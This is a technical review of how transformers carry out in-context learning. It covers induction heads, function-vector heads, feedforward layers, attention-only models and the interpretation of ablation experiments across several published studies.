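$$e_1\, f_1\, e_2\, f_2 \dots e_k\, f_k\ ?$$

Bob's marker is a question mark just before the bit he needs and 0 everywhere else. The sequence ends with another question mark, so the correct induction output there is the bit Bob needs.

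In a single attention layer, each head's output at the final question mark is a weighted average over the tokens. Each token's contribution depends only on that token, its position and the question mark, so Alice can summarise all her tokens for each head with their weighted average and total weight. Bob can then combine these with his own tokens. Alice's message takes $hmp$ bits, up to a constant factor, so $hmp$ must grow with $k$. This summary no longer works with two layers, because the first layer can move information from Bob's markers into the positions that hold Alice's bits.

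*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) cites a similar limit for recognising correctly nested brackets, so copying isn't the only task that needs a second layer. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers are enough for induction heads that match several preceding tokens instead of one, however many they match.

### Separating the first layer's two routes

A head in the first layer can influence the answer through what it adds to the residual stream, either directly or by way of the second layer. Removing the head removes both effects.

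*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) separates the first-layer heads' direct effect on the output from their effect through the second layer in a two-layer model. It saved the second layer's attention patterns and value vectors from a normal run, then removed the first-layer heads' output while the second layer used the saved copies. Accuracy fell only from 99.99% to 99.98%, so by the end of training the first-layer heads were contributing almost entirely through the second layer. Earlier in training, they had also helped directly.

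The opposite test, removing only what the second layer receives, would show whether the first-layer heads compute anything useful for Chaudhry and Gadkari's Task B.

### Induction heads in language models

Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic argue in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads drive in-context learning. They studied 34 transformers on ordinary text, without worked examples. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th, which shows how much the extra context improves the model's predictions.

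In models with at least two layers, this gain rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and then stayed there. A gain of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times the probability it would without the extra context. Induction heads formed during the same period. The one-layer models formed no induction heads and gained little from the extra context.

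Sanford and colleagues' theorem doesn't explain that failure. The small models had 12 heads per layer, vectors of 768 numbers and room for 8,192 tokens. With 16-bit numbers, $hmp$ would be about 147,000, well above the theorem's minimum for that length. The failure is evidence about what such models learn, rather than what they could represent.

Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is also weak evidence that induction heads cause the gain, because one-layer models differ from deeper ones in many ways. The sudden improvement might come when a model learns to combine layers in general, with induction as only one of the results.

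They therefore tried adding the missing ingredient to a one-layer model. A head decides where to attend by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position. They changed the key at position $j$ to

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. When it is close to 0, the key at B's position is the key of the A before it. A single head can then match the current A with that key and copy B.

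With this change, one-layer models did develop the gain, and two-layer models developed it earlier in training. This is much stronger evidence than the comparison of depths, because the change doesn't add a layer. It isn't conclusive, since the new keys would help any mechanism that needs to know what came before a token. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain and that bigger models may have other mechanisms.

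### Removing one head at a time

They also removed individual heads from the small models by setting each head's output to zero, without retraining. In the models without feedforward layers, almost all of the gain from context appeared to come from the induction heads.

The main experiments ran the model twice. The first run left the model intact and saved every attention pattern. The second removed one head's output and forced all the other heads to use the saved patterns. If the removed head is the block 1 head that records previous tokens, the induction head in block 2 still attends to B, because its pattern comes from the intact run. The test can therefore make a previous-token head look unimportant even when induction depends on it. The test measures what a head contributes to the content that later layers receive, but not its effect on where later heads attend.

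In a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes a replication that tested the account by replacing the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealised versions. Making the previous-token head attend exactly one step back recovered 99% of the loss that removing the head would have caused. For the induction head, a simple rule that attended to exact matches, or to the first token, recovered about 65%, and allowing for two-token matches recovered another 10%. The textbook description therefore leaves about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained.

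### Why damage can raise the score

Removing most of the other heads increased the gain from context, apparently because the damaged models left more tokens that context could help predict. The gain is the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th, so it grows whenever the first loss rises by more than the second.

A simplified calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose the model predicts a fraction $a$ of tokens from its weights, and every token it fails to predict costs $L$ nats. At the 500th token, the context lets it predict a fraction $c$ of the tokens it would otherwise have missed. The gain is

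$$(1-a)L - (1-a)(1-c)L = c\,(1-a)\,L$$

A smaller $a$ makes this larger. With $L = 5$ and $c = 0.2$, lowering $a$ from 0.6 to 0.5 has the following effect:

| Model | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Gain from context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Damaged | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The damaged model is worse at both positions, and its ability to use the context hasn't changed, but its score is a quarter higher.

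The same weakness makes it hard to compare models of different sizes. After the sudden improvement, the gain was about 0.4 nats in models ranging from a small two-layer model to one with 13 billion parameters. The larger models predicted better throughout, but most of their advantage appeared within the first ten tokens, so the subtraction cancelled it out.

### What changes with feedforward layers

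In a model without feedforward layers, the output scores are close to a sum of contributions from the attention heads, plus a term that depends only on the current token. When the attention patterns are frozen, removing a head subtracts its contribution, so the effect is fairly easy to interpret.

Feedforward layers make it harder to judge a head's importance by removing it, because they transform the heads' outputs in combination. Removing a head can shift a feedforward layer's input enough to disrupt it, even if the head's output had no useful role there. Useful heads can also seem unimportant when a feedforward layer uses two of them but works well enough with either, because removing one at a time does little damage. In their six-layer model with feedforward layers, Olsson and colleagues found one induction head whose removal had the opposite effect on the gain to removing other induction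 heads, and they could not explain why.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes the evidence that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning as strong for small attention-only models, but "only suggestive" for models with feedforward layers. The experiments did not remove heads from the larger models. The compute needed to test every head grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 4/3, so a model 1,000 times larger would need about 10,000 times as much.

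For the larger models they relied on observation instead. One head in a 40-layer model met their definition of an induction head because it copied repeated random sequences. They also gave the model worked examples such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colons, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the same category, compared with about 25% if attention were spread evenly over four equally common categories. This makes it plausible that induction heads help with few-shot tasks, but without removing the head they couldn't tell whether the model's answers depended on it.

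## What do the feedforward layers contribute?

Attention has to carry information from the examples to the query, but the feedforward layers may still do much of the computation that turns this information into an answer.

### Two kinds of feedforward-only model

"Feedforward only" can describe two very different networks. One is a transformer minus its attention, like Lu and colleagues' feedforward-only forecaster, which cannot use its context. The other is an ordinary multilayer perceptron (MLP) that receives all the examples and the query as one long list of numbers. If $x_j$ is the part of the list that comes from item $j$, its first layer computes

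$$h = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_j W_j x_j + b\Big)$$

Because of the sum over $j$, every unit can depend on the whole context. The matrices $W_j$ are the same for every input, unlike attention weights, which depend on the input.

In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, William Tong and Cengiz Pehlevan trained networks of this second kind. In their regression task, each example pairs eight numbers $x_i$ with a value $y_i = x_i \cdot \beta$ plus noise. Every input has a new $\beta$, so the network has to infer it from the examples. They compared MLPs with transformers and with MLP-Mixers, which alternate between an MLP that mixes positions and an MLP that mixes the features within each position. All three came close to the lowest possible error with enough training compute, though transformers did slightly better than the other two when compute was more limited.

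With more than 26 examples in context, the plain MLP failed to learn the task and did about as well as a model that always answers zero. The lack of attention can't explain this failure, because the Mixer also has no attention and stayed close to the optimum even with very long contexts. A likelier explanation is that the plain MLP has separate weights for every item and must learn what to do with an example anew for each position, while the Mixer reuses its feature-mixing weights across positions.

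In Tong and Pehlevan's classification task, the context contains four examples from each of two clusters of points, and the query comes from one of those clusters. The plain MLP handled long contexts well, and at low compute it had a somewhat lower loss than the transformer. To rule out memorised labels, they tested the networks on new clusters and on old clusters with their labels swapped. All three types of network passed once the training data contained enough different clusters, though the plain MLP needed somewhat more than the others.

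In-context learning therefore does not always require attention. These tasks are small and artificial, however, and Tong and Pehlevan leave open whether MLPs would perform as well as transformers on real tasks at scale.

### Removing the feedforward layers instead

*A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* removes the feedforward layers instead of the attention blocks. This also reduces the number of parameters, the compute per token and the number of processing steps. The study therefore compares one attention-only model, with 20 layers and 24 million parameters, with three standard transformers that each match it in one of these respects. All four models trained on 105 billion tokens.

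| What the standard transformer matches | Layers | Parameters | Its lead in log loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 20 | 87 million | 0.470 |
| Training compute | 9 | 43 million | 0.263 |
| Parameters | 4 | 24 million | 0.0055 |

A lead of 0.470 nats means the standard model typically gives the correct token about 1.6 times the probability that the other model does. With equal parameters, the probability it gives is only about half a percent higher. Two pairs of runs agreed on the equal-parameter lead to within 0.0001 nats. In a third pair, the standard model became unstable near the end of training and finished behind the other model.

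Extra attention layers can replace feedforward layers almost completely, though at about twice the compute per token. With the same number of parameters, the attention-only model has five times as many attention layers, which may do work that feedforward layers would otherwise do.

The small remaining gap is concentrated in one part of the text. Each training document has a question, a reasoning trace and an answer, and the study measures the gap separately for each part. Negative numbers mean the attention-only model did better.

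| Part of the document | Share of tokens | Standard model's lead after 31 billion tokens | After 105 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 5.8% | 0.052 | 0.038 |
| Reasoning trace | 57.2% | 0.008 | −0.004 |
| Answer | 35.9% | 0.011 | −0.007 |

The question comes first, so its tokens have the least text before them. By the end of training, the standard model did better than the other model only on those tokens. Both models had seen nearly all of these documents in training, so the figures can show where the gap is but not how large it would be on new text.

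The researchers first predicted that the gap would be largest on answers that depend on memorised facts, but the data contradicted this. They then proposed that feedforward layers help when the context provides little useful information. From this they predicted a gap of 0.02 to 0.05 nats for models trained on educational web text, and a new pair of models showed a gap of 0.040. This result supports the revised account, but the evidence comes from a single pair.

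Benchmark results depend on the training text as well as the architecture. On science questions with a supporting passage, the attention-only model scored 74.2% and the standard model 66.1%. On Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, the standard model scored higher, with 13.4% against 11.1%. When both models were trained on web text, their science scores were almost the same (70.5% and 70.7%), and the attention-only model scored higher on Lambada, with 20.3% against 18.1%.

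The study attributes the attention-only model's deficit on low-context tokens to a loss of stored knowledge, but its mathematics suggests another possible cause, which is that the model can compute less on those tokens even if it stores just as much knowledge. When the input is a single token, an attention-only network is almost linear, because the only nonlinear step in each layer is a rescaling by one number. A standard transformer can still apply a complicated function to that token. As the context grows, attention can supply the missing nonlinearity, because the attention shares depend on the contents of the tokens.

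The results on answers somewhat support this second explanation, since the attention-only model led even on memorisation exercises by the end of training. That evidence isn't decisive, because the reasoning trace before an answer may already contain the fact. The models are also very small. The largest has 87 million parameters, compared with 66 billion in OPT-66B, a language model from which researchers have also removed feedforward layers.

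### When the model needs both parts

Removing parts of a trained model gives very different results. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examines TabPFNv2, a 12-block transformer that reads a table with some labelled rows and predicts the labels of the others. The labelled rows are its in-context examples. In each block, one attention step mixes information across rows and another across columns.

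In block 9, they forced each query row to attend equally to all the labelled rows, and accuracy over 49 datasets fell from 0.874 to 0.488. They also report that zeroing the feedforward layer in any single block lowers accuracy to about the same level.

Equal attention gives nearly the same score as always choosing the most common class, which would score 0.498. Biloš and colleagues could predict most of the intact model's output by treating the attention in block 9 as a vote, in which each labelled row counts towards its own class in proportion to its share of attention. The probabilities from this vote had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's own. If every row has the same weight, the most common class wins whatever the query, which is why the two scores are so close. The altered model probably still uses the examples to find the most common class, but it no longer uses them to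 tell one query from another.

The model can no longer predict the labels in these tables when either the attention blocks or the feedforward layers are removed. Because the labels are not facts that the weights could supply, the feedforward layers must help turn the examples into answers rather than only store facts.

Chaudhry and Gadkari's Task A shows how this can happen, if attention gathers the class averages and a feedforward layer compares the query with them. Removing either step lowers accuracy to 50%. If we credited each step with the accuracy lost by removing it, each would get the whole gain from context, about 29 points, and the total would be 58. In TabPFNv2, making attention equal in one block lowers performance by almost 39 points, and removing any one of the 12 feedforward layers lowers it by roughly the same amount. These 13 losses add up to about 500 points, so they can't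 be shares of the model's performance.

A large loss can also occur when the information is still there. To test for this, Biloš and colleagues trained a probe, a linear classifier that predicts the labels from the model's internal state. The probe was right 78.0% of the time when it used the state after block 9 of the intact model. Its accuracy was 45.1% when they zeroed the feedforward layer in block 9 and 40.4% when they zeroed the one in block 0.

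They then trained new probes on the models with a feedforward layer removed, using 11 of the datasets. Removing the layer in block 9 lowered the new probe's score by only 6.3 points compared with the intact model. The losses were below 2 points for blocks 1 to 4, about 20 for blocks 5 and 6, and 48.1 for block 0. Blocks 10 and 11 come after the point where the probe reads the state, yet removing their layers still gave losses of 1.5 and 2.9 points, so differences of that size are probably noise.

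For most blocks, then, the labels remain easy to decode from the damaged state, but the later layers can't use them in their new form. This would explain why zeroing any one feedforward layer can ruin the model's own predictions while a new probe still works. Block 0 is the exception, since even a new probe loses about half its accuracy when that block's feedforward layer is zeroed.

Removing one block at a time can also miss a mechanism the model needs. In TabICLv2, a related model, removing any one of the 12 main blocks lowers performance by less than 3 points, but forcing equal attention in all 12 lowers it by 29. The model therefore needs selective attention somewhere in those blocks, though no single block is essential.

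### The context as a change to the feedforward weights

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) analyze the connection between attention and the feedforward layer. They prove that deleting the context leaves the output for a query unchanged if the feedforward weights are changed in a particular way.

Let $a$ be the output of attention at the query's position without the context, and $a_C$ the output with it. Let $W$ be the first weight matrix of the feedforward layer. With the context, the layer starts by computing $Wa_C$. To get the same result from $a$, we need a change $\Delta W$ for which $(W+\Delta W)a = Wa_C$. As long as $a$ isn't zero, the smallest such change, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

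$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C-a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

This works because $a^\top a = \lVert a\rVert^2$, so multiplying $\Delta W$ by $a$ gives exactly the missing part, $W(a_C-a)$. The change has rank one, meaning all its columns are multiples of the same vector. A rank-one change can capture the context's effect on this layer for one query, however long the context is.

Take a case with two numbers per vector:

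$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad a=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad a_C=\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The context adds $(2,0)$ to the output of attention, and $\lVert a\rVert^2 = 2$, so

$$\Delta W=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad (W+\Delta W)\,a=\begin{pmatrix}2&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5\\1\end{pmatrix}=Wa_C$$

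In a real transformer, the residual stream also carries the output of attention around the feedforward layer. Matching the full output therefore requires a second change, which adds $a_C-a$ to the constant term at the end of the feedforward layer. With both changes in every block, the result holds for a whole stack of blocks. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every position in the input and to the layer normalisation that modern transformers use. In that version, $a$ and $a_C$ are the complete inputs to the feedforward layer without and with the context.

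In a 10-layer transformer, Dherin and colleagues found that the two computations differed by about $10^{-6}$. This confirms the algebra, but the identity holds for any text and any weights, including random ones, so it isn't evidence that the model learns from its examples.

The identity doesn't show that the learning happens in the feedforward layer either. The model never computes $\Delta W$, and calculating it requires $a_C$, which already contains everything attention brought from the context. One could equally well say that the weights stay the same and their input changes, which is what actually happens.

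The change in weights also depends on the query. Suppose a second query has $a' = (1,-1)$, and the context again adds $(2,0)$. The $\Delta W$ from the first query has no effect on it, because the two entries in its top row cancel. The second query needs a different change:

$$\Delta W'=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

A context is therefore not generally equivalent to one new set of feedforward weights. Dherin and colleagues tested how well a single weight change could approximate a context's effect, using a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression. They fitted the change to between 1 and 100 queries with the same context, and the modified model predicted new queries better when the change had been fitted to more queries. At least for this simple task, one fixed change can come close to replacing the context.

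### When removing a feedforward layer strengthens the context

Attention and feedforward layers do sometimes learn different parts of a task. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, built a task in which the context and a fixed association suggest different answers. Each input is a sequence of 256 tokens with its own randomly chosen target token. A trigger token appears repeatedly in the sequence, followed half the time by the target and half the time by a noise token that is the same in every sequence. The sequence ends with the trigger, and the model must predict the next token. It can learn from the trigger alone that the noise token is likely, but it has to use the context to identify the target.

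A trained two-layer transformer correctly gave the noise token a probability of about 0.5. When Chen and colleagues removed the second feedforward layer, the model gave the target a probability of about 0.98. The second layer's attention had learned to pick out the targets that followed earlier triggers and ignore the noise tokens, while the feedforward layer had learned to predict noise after a trigger.

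Whether this removal improves the model depends on the score. Chen and colleagues measured how well it predicted the target. On data like its training data, where noise follows half the time, the intact model's log loss is close to the best possible value of 1 bit. The model without the layer leaves a probability of at most 0.02 for the noise token, so its loss is at least

$$-0.5\log_2 0.98 - 0.5\log_2 0.02 \approx 2.8 \text{ bits}$$

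The removal improves the use of the context but makes the model much worse at the task it learned.

This result also limits what we can infer from Dherin and colleagues' identity. Without the second feedforward layer, that block has no feedforward weights for the context to "change", yet the context still determines the answer almost completely. Information from the context reaches the output directly through the residual stream.

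The division of labour seems to arise because feedforward layers and attention learn at different speeds. Chen and colleagues analysed the first training step of a simplified model. The feedforward layer receives only the last position, which always contains the trigger, so it gets a clear signal that noise often follows. Attention starts by averaging over the whole sequence, which weakens the same signal by a factor equal to the number of ordinary tokens in the vocabulary. The feedforward layer therefore learns the association first. When a model has no feedforward layers, attention stores both the association and the information needed for the lookup. This agrees with the results for attention-only language models, which also learned to work without feedforward layers.

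Chen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in pretrained language models. They simplified some of the feedforward layers' weight matrices by keeping only the strongest components, rather than removing the layers. Given "Madrid is located in", Pythia-1B gave "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" 0.079. After the change, "the" fell to 0.027 and "Spain" rose to 0.300.

They count this as reasoning from context because the model has to combine "Madrid" with "located in". But "Spain" doesn't appear in the prompt, so it must come from the model's weights. The change weakened a common continuation so that the model produced a more specific one, which is different from favouring the context over stored knowledge.

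Their results on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, are more directly relevant to in-context learning because they involve worked examples. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with one example and with eight, before and after they simplified the feedforward weights.

| Model | One example: before, after | Eight examples: before, after | Gain from seven more examples: before, after |
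|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0, 66.1 | 82.7, 82.3 | 26.7, 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7, 46.1 | 56.0, 53.8 | 11.3, 7.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6, 73.6 | 79.7, 77.0 | 7.1, 3.4 |

After the change, all three models did better than before with one example and worse with eight. The extra examples therefore helped them less, whereas we would expect them to help more if the deleted components only made the context harder to use. Those components may help the models use additional examples. Alternatively, simplifying the weights may give some of the same help as the examples, perhaps by suppressing generic answers, and so leave less for the examples to add.

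## Which heads and connections carry the examples in a pretrained model?

Removing a whole attention block is too coarse a test for a large language model because it removes heads with different functions. Each of the 32 layers in Llama-3-8B has 32 attention heads, and one layer can contain a head that retrieves labels from the examples alongside heads that process the query's own words. Researchers may therefore remove only selected heads and compare the damage with that from removing the same number of randomly chosen heads. They may also keep all the heads and block attention between chosen positions, which is called attention knockout.

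### Which heads to remove, and what to compare them with

To find induction heads, researchers usually give the model a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact copy. At each token in the copy, they measure how much attention a head gives to the token that followed the earlier occurrence. The average is the head's induction score, also called its prefix-matching score. With a 50-token sequence repeated once, a head that spread its attention evenly would score below 0.02. Heads in Llama-3-8B score up to 0.98.

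A high score only shows where a head attends on random text. To find out whether the model needs the highest-scoring heads for a few-shot task, researchers remove them and compare the effect with that of removing random heads, since removing almost any part of a network does some harm.

Studies choose the random heads for comparison in different ways. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) compares removing the top 2% of heads in each layer with removing the same number of random heads per layer. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) draws its random heads from outside the top 300 by induction score. Matching by layer controls for the possibility that the chosen heads are in layers that matter more. Excluding high scorers keeps the heads under study out of the comparison group, which matters when an experiment removes many heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, a random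 20% would include about four of the top 20, so removing them would cause some of the same damage.

### A model with most of its heads missing

An early large-scale experiment asked how many heads a model could do without. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, studied OPT-66B, which has 4,608 heads in 64 layers. Testing each head separately would have taken too much computation, so they estimated its importance from gradients:

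$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|A_h^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_h}\right|$$

Here $A_h$ is the head's output and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the correct answer. The product approximates how much the loss would change if the output were zero. They removed each of the 64 feedforward layers in turn and measured the change in accuracy. They then removed components 10% at a time, starting with the least important, and tested the model on 14 tasks.

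Average accuracy barely changed until about 70% of the heads had been removed. The table shows the results of removing heads and feedforward layers together.

| Examples in the prompt | Heads removed | Feedforward layers removed | Drop in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 20% | 5 points |
| One | 70% | 10% | 6 points |
| Five | 60% | 20% | 4 points |

The removals in the first row took out about 24 billion of the model's 66 billion parameters. But the prompts in that row contained no examples, so the result reflects how well the model does the tasks in general. The amounts removed also differ between rows, so we can't subtract one score from another to find how much of the gain from context survived.

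The importance rankings don't isolate the use of examples either. The ranking for prompts with five examples had an average correlation of 0.41 with the ranking for one example and 0.37 with the ranking for none. If a separate set of heads handled the examples, we would expect a larger difference between these two correlations. The formula also ignores the direction of a head's effect, so it can give a high score to a head that makes the answers worse.

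Removing feedforward layers gave a clearer sign of a difference between prompts with and without examples. Without examples, accuracy held up until about 20% of these layers were removed, but with examples it began to fall sharply after 10%. This fits the evidence that feedforward layers help turn examples into answers.

Bansal and colleagues also found that heads with high induction scores tended to be among the important ones, especially for prompts with examples. They did not test this by removing the induction heads.

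### Removing the induction heads

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ran that test on Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They removed the top 1% or 3% of heads by induction score (about 10 or 31 heads in Llama-3-8B). For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers. They removed each head by replacing its output with its average over ordinary text.

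The artificial tasks used the labels "Foo" and "Bar". In one, the model had to recognise letter sequences with a repeated pair, such as "X H X H". In another, a fruit followed by an animal was labelled "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession was labelled "Bar". The examples never used the query's combination of words, so the model couldn't answer by finding an exact match. The table shows accuracy with ten examples.

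| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

The models scored about 50% without examples. Relative to that baseline, removing the top 1% of heads from Llama left 23% of its gain from context on the letter task, while removing random heads left 87%. Removing 3% left 4% and 72%, respectively. Because removing random heads also did appreciable harm, the 40-point fall from removing the top 3% can't all be due to losing induction.

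The size of the effect also depends on the number of examples. On word pairs, removing the top 1% of heads from Llama destroyed a third of the gain with five examples but only 6% with ten. Ten examples may contain enough information for the remaining heads to produce most of the gain. An experimenter who tested only ten examples and removed only 1% of the heads could have concluded that induction heads hardly matter for this task.

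Crosbie and Shutova then tested the damaged models on ordinary language tasks, with ten examples and with none. On a test of whether sentences are subjective, removing the top 1% of Llama's heads reduced the gain from examples by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On SST-2 the reduction was 113%, meaning the examples now made the model worse. That percentage calls for some caution because the gain from examples on film reviews can be small to begin with. On nearly all the tasks, removing induction heads lowered the score with examples more than the score without them. Removing random heads did not produce this pattern.

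Recognising patterns in the examples seems to depend on several heads. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), removing only the top induction head from Llama-3.1-8B had little effect on this ability, but removing more than three effectively disabled it.

### Function-vector heads

Another kind of head, the function-vector (FV) head, may be responsible for some of this. When the examples in a prompt pair words with their opposites, for instance, FV heads produce a vector that represents the task "give the opposite". Adding this function vector to the residual stream can make the model produce opposites even when the prompt has no useful examples.

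Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, identify these heads as follows:

1. Run the model on many correct prompts for a task, and average each head's output to get $\bar a$.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt with one head's output replaced by $\bar a$.
4. Score the head by the increase in the probability of the correct answer.

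If the correct answer has a probability of 10% after shuffling and 16% after the replacement, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt. An induction score measures where a head attends and an FV score measures the effect of its output, so one head can score highly on both.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector (FV) heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, taking the top 2% of heads on each score. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. Yet a typical FV head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high on FV score. As an experimenter removes more of the top heads on one score, the removals increasingly include top heads on the other.

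To separate the effects of induction heads and FV heads, they removed induction heads while sparing the top 2% of FV heads, then removed FV heads while sparing the top induction heads. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models above a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing the remaining FV heads still reduced accuracy a lot. They conclude that few-shot learning depends mainly on FV heads, especially in larger models.

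*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selects FV heads by their sensitivity to the labels in the examples and finds that some push the model away from the correct answer. Setting these heads to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across three Pythia models and two families of rules. Removing helpful and harmful heads together shows only their net effect, which can understate how much the helpful heads contribute.

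The importance of each kind also changes during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared, so something other than fully formed FV heads must have produced the early improvement. Many heads that became FV heads had high induction scores earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may help the FV mechanism develop, and that removing induction heads during training would help test this.

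### Can metric, overlap or size explain the disagreement?

Yin and Steinhardt say their conclusion differs from earlier ones because other studies used a different metric, ignored the correlation between the two kinds of head, and sometimes looked only at small models.

The choice of metric explains much of Yin and Steinhardt's disagreement with Olsson and colleagues, who measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. When Yin and Steinhardt used this metric, their result reversed in models above 345 million parameters, and removing induction heads did more harm than removing FV heads. But Crosbie and Shutova measured accuracy with worked examples, as Yin and Steinhardt did, so the metric can't explain why those two studies disagree.

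Model size can't explain the disagreement either. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered less in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, but Crosbie and Shutova found large effects in models with 8 and 20 billion.

Overlap is a better candidate, since Crosbie and Shutova did not spare FV heads. Their ten highest-scoring heads in Llama-3-8B may have included several that also act as FV heads. But neither study measured the overlap in Llama-3-8B, and it was zero in most of Yin and Steinhardt's models. If it were also zero in Llama-3-8B, removing the top 1% would remove the same heads whether or not the top FV heads were spared, and Crosbie and Shutova saw some of their largest effects from that removal.

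The experiment leaves the shared heads in place, so any induction they perform remains. The result therefore shows that the model can do without heads that specialise in induction, but not that it can do without induction.

The choice of tasks may also matter. Yin and Steinhardt's 19 tasks include translating English words into German and naming a person's occupation. The answers to these are in the model's weights, and the examples mainly indicate which question to answer, which a vector representing the task is well suited to do. In the Foo/Bar tasks, the model has to learn from the context which label goes with which pattern, which is closer to looking something up. This difference is probably only part of the explanation, because some of the 19 tasks also depend on information in the prompt. Running both kinds of removal on both sets of tasks in one model would help show how much the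 tasks matter.

### Models that reuse their layers

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, ran both kinds of removal on several models that differ in how they get their depth. The standard model has all 36 layers from the start of training. The grown model starts with four layers and repeatedly adds a copy of its middle four until it has 36. Each copy then continues to train separately. The looped model has 28 distinct layers and applies eight of them twice. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

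The pattern from Yin and Steinhardt held in all three models. Removing FV heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, and the reverse was true for the difference in loss between early and late tokens. But when Kapl and colleagues removed a large share of the heads, losing induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the standard one on both measures. How a model acquires its depth therefore seems to affect which heads it relies on.

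Copying spreads induction heads through the grown model. Its 12 strongest induction heads came from only four heads in the original four layers, and ten of the 12 came from two of those four.

They also measured the damage at each position in ordinary text, which helps explain why the two metrics disagree. With 9% of heads removed, the damage from removing FV heads appeared early in the text and then mostly levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. For example, if removing FV heads raised the loss by 0.3 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token, the drop in loss between those positions would stay the same. If removing induction heads raised the loss by 0.1 nats at the 50th token and 0.25 at the 500th, that drop would shrink by 0.15 nats, even though the damage would be smaller at both positions.

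Some of the differences could come from chance in training, because they trained only one model of each kind at each size. They also replaced head outputs at every position when measuring loss on ordinary text, but only at the final position and during the answer when measuring few-shot performance. The few-shot test therefore does not remove anything induction heads do earlier in the prompt, and it may favour FV heads, which they had identified by their effect at the last position.

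### A lower score or a slower improvement

An ablation can lower a model's score without removing its ability to learn from more context. Researchers have to measure accuracy at several context lengths to tell whether that ability remains.

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* does this with random walks on a grid. Each of the 16 squares in a four-by-four grid is named with an ordinary word, such as "apple" or "milk". Llama-3.1-8B receives the words along a 1,400-step walk, and the score is the total probability it gives to words that could come next. An induction head can solve this task because any word that followed "apple" earlier must be next to it on the grid.

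The experiment removed up to 32 of the model's 1,024 heads, ranked either by how strongly they perform induction or by how consistently they attend to the previous token. Removing the top induction heads lowered the model's score, but the score still rose as the walk got longer, which it no longer did when the top previous-token heads were removed. Removing 32 random heads did little harm.

The two steps of induction can explain this. Previous-token heads store a record at each word of the word before it, and induction heads use these records. If the strongest induction heads are removed, weaker ones can still use the records, and a longer walk gives them more records to use. Removing the previous-token heads deprives every induction head of the records.

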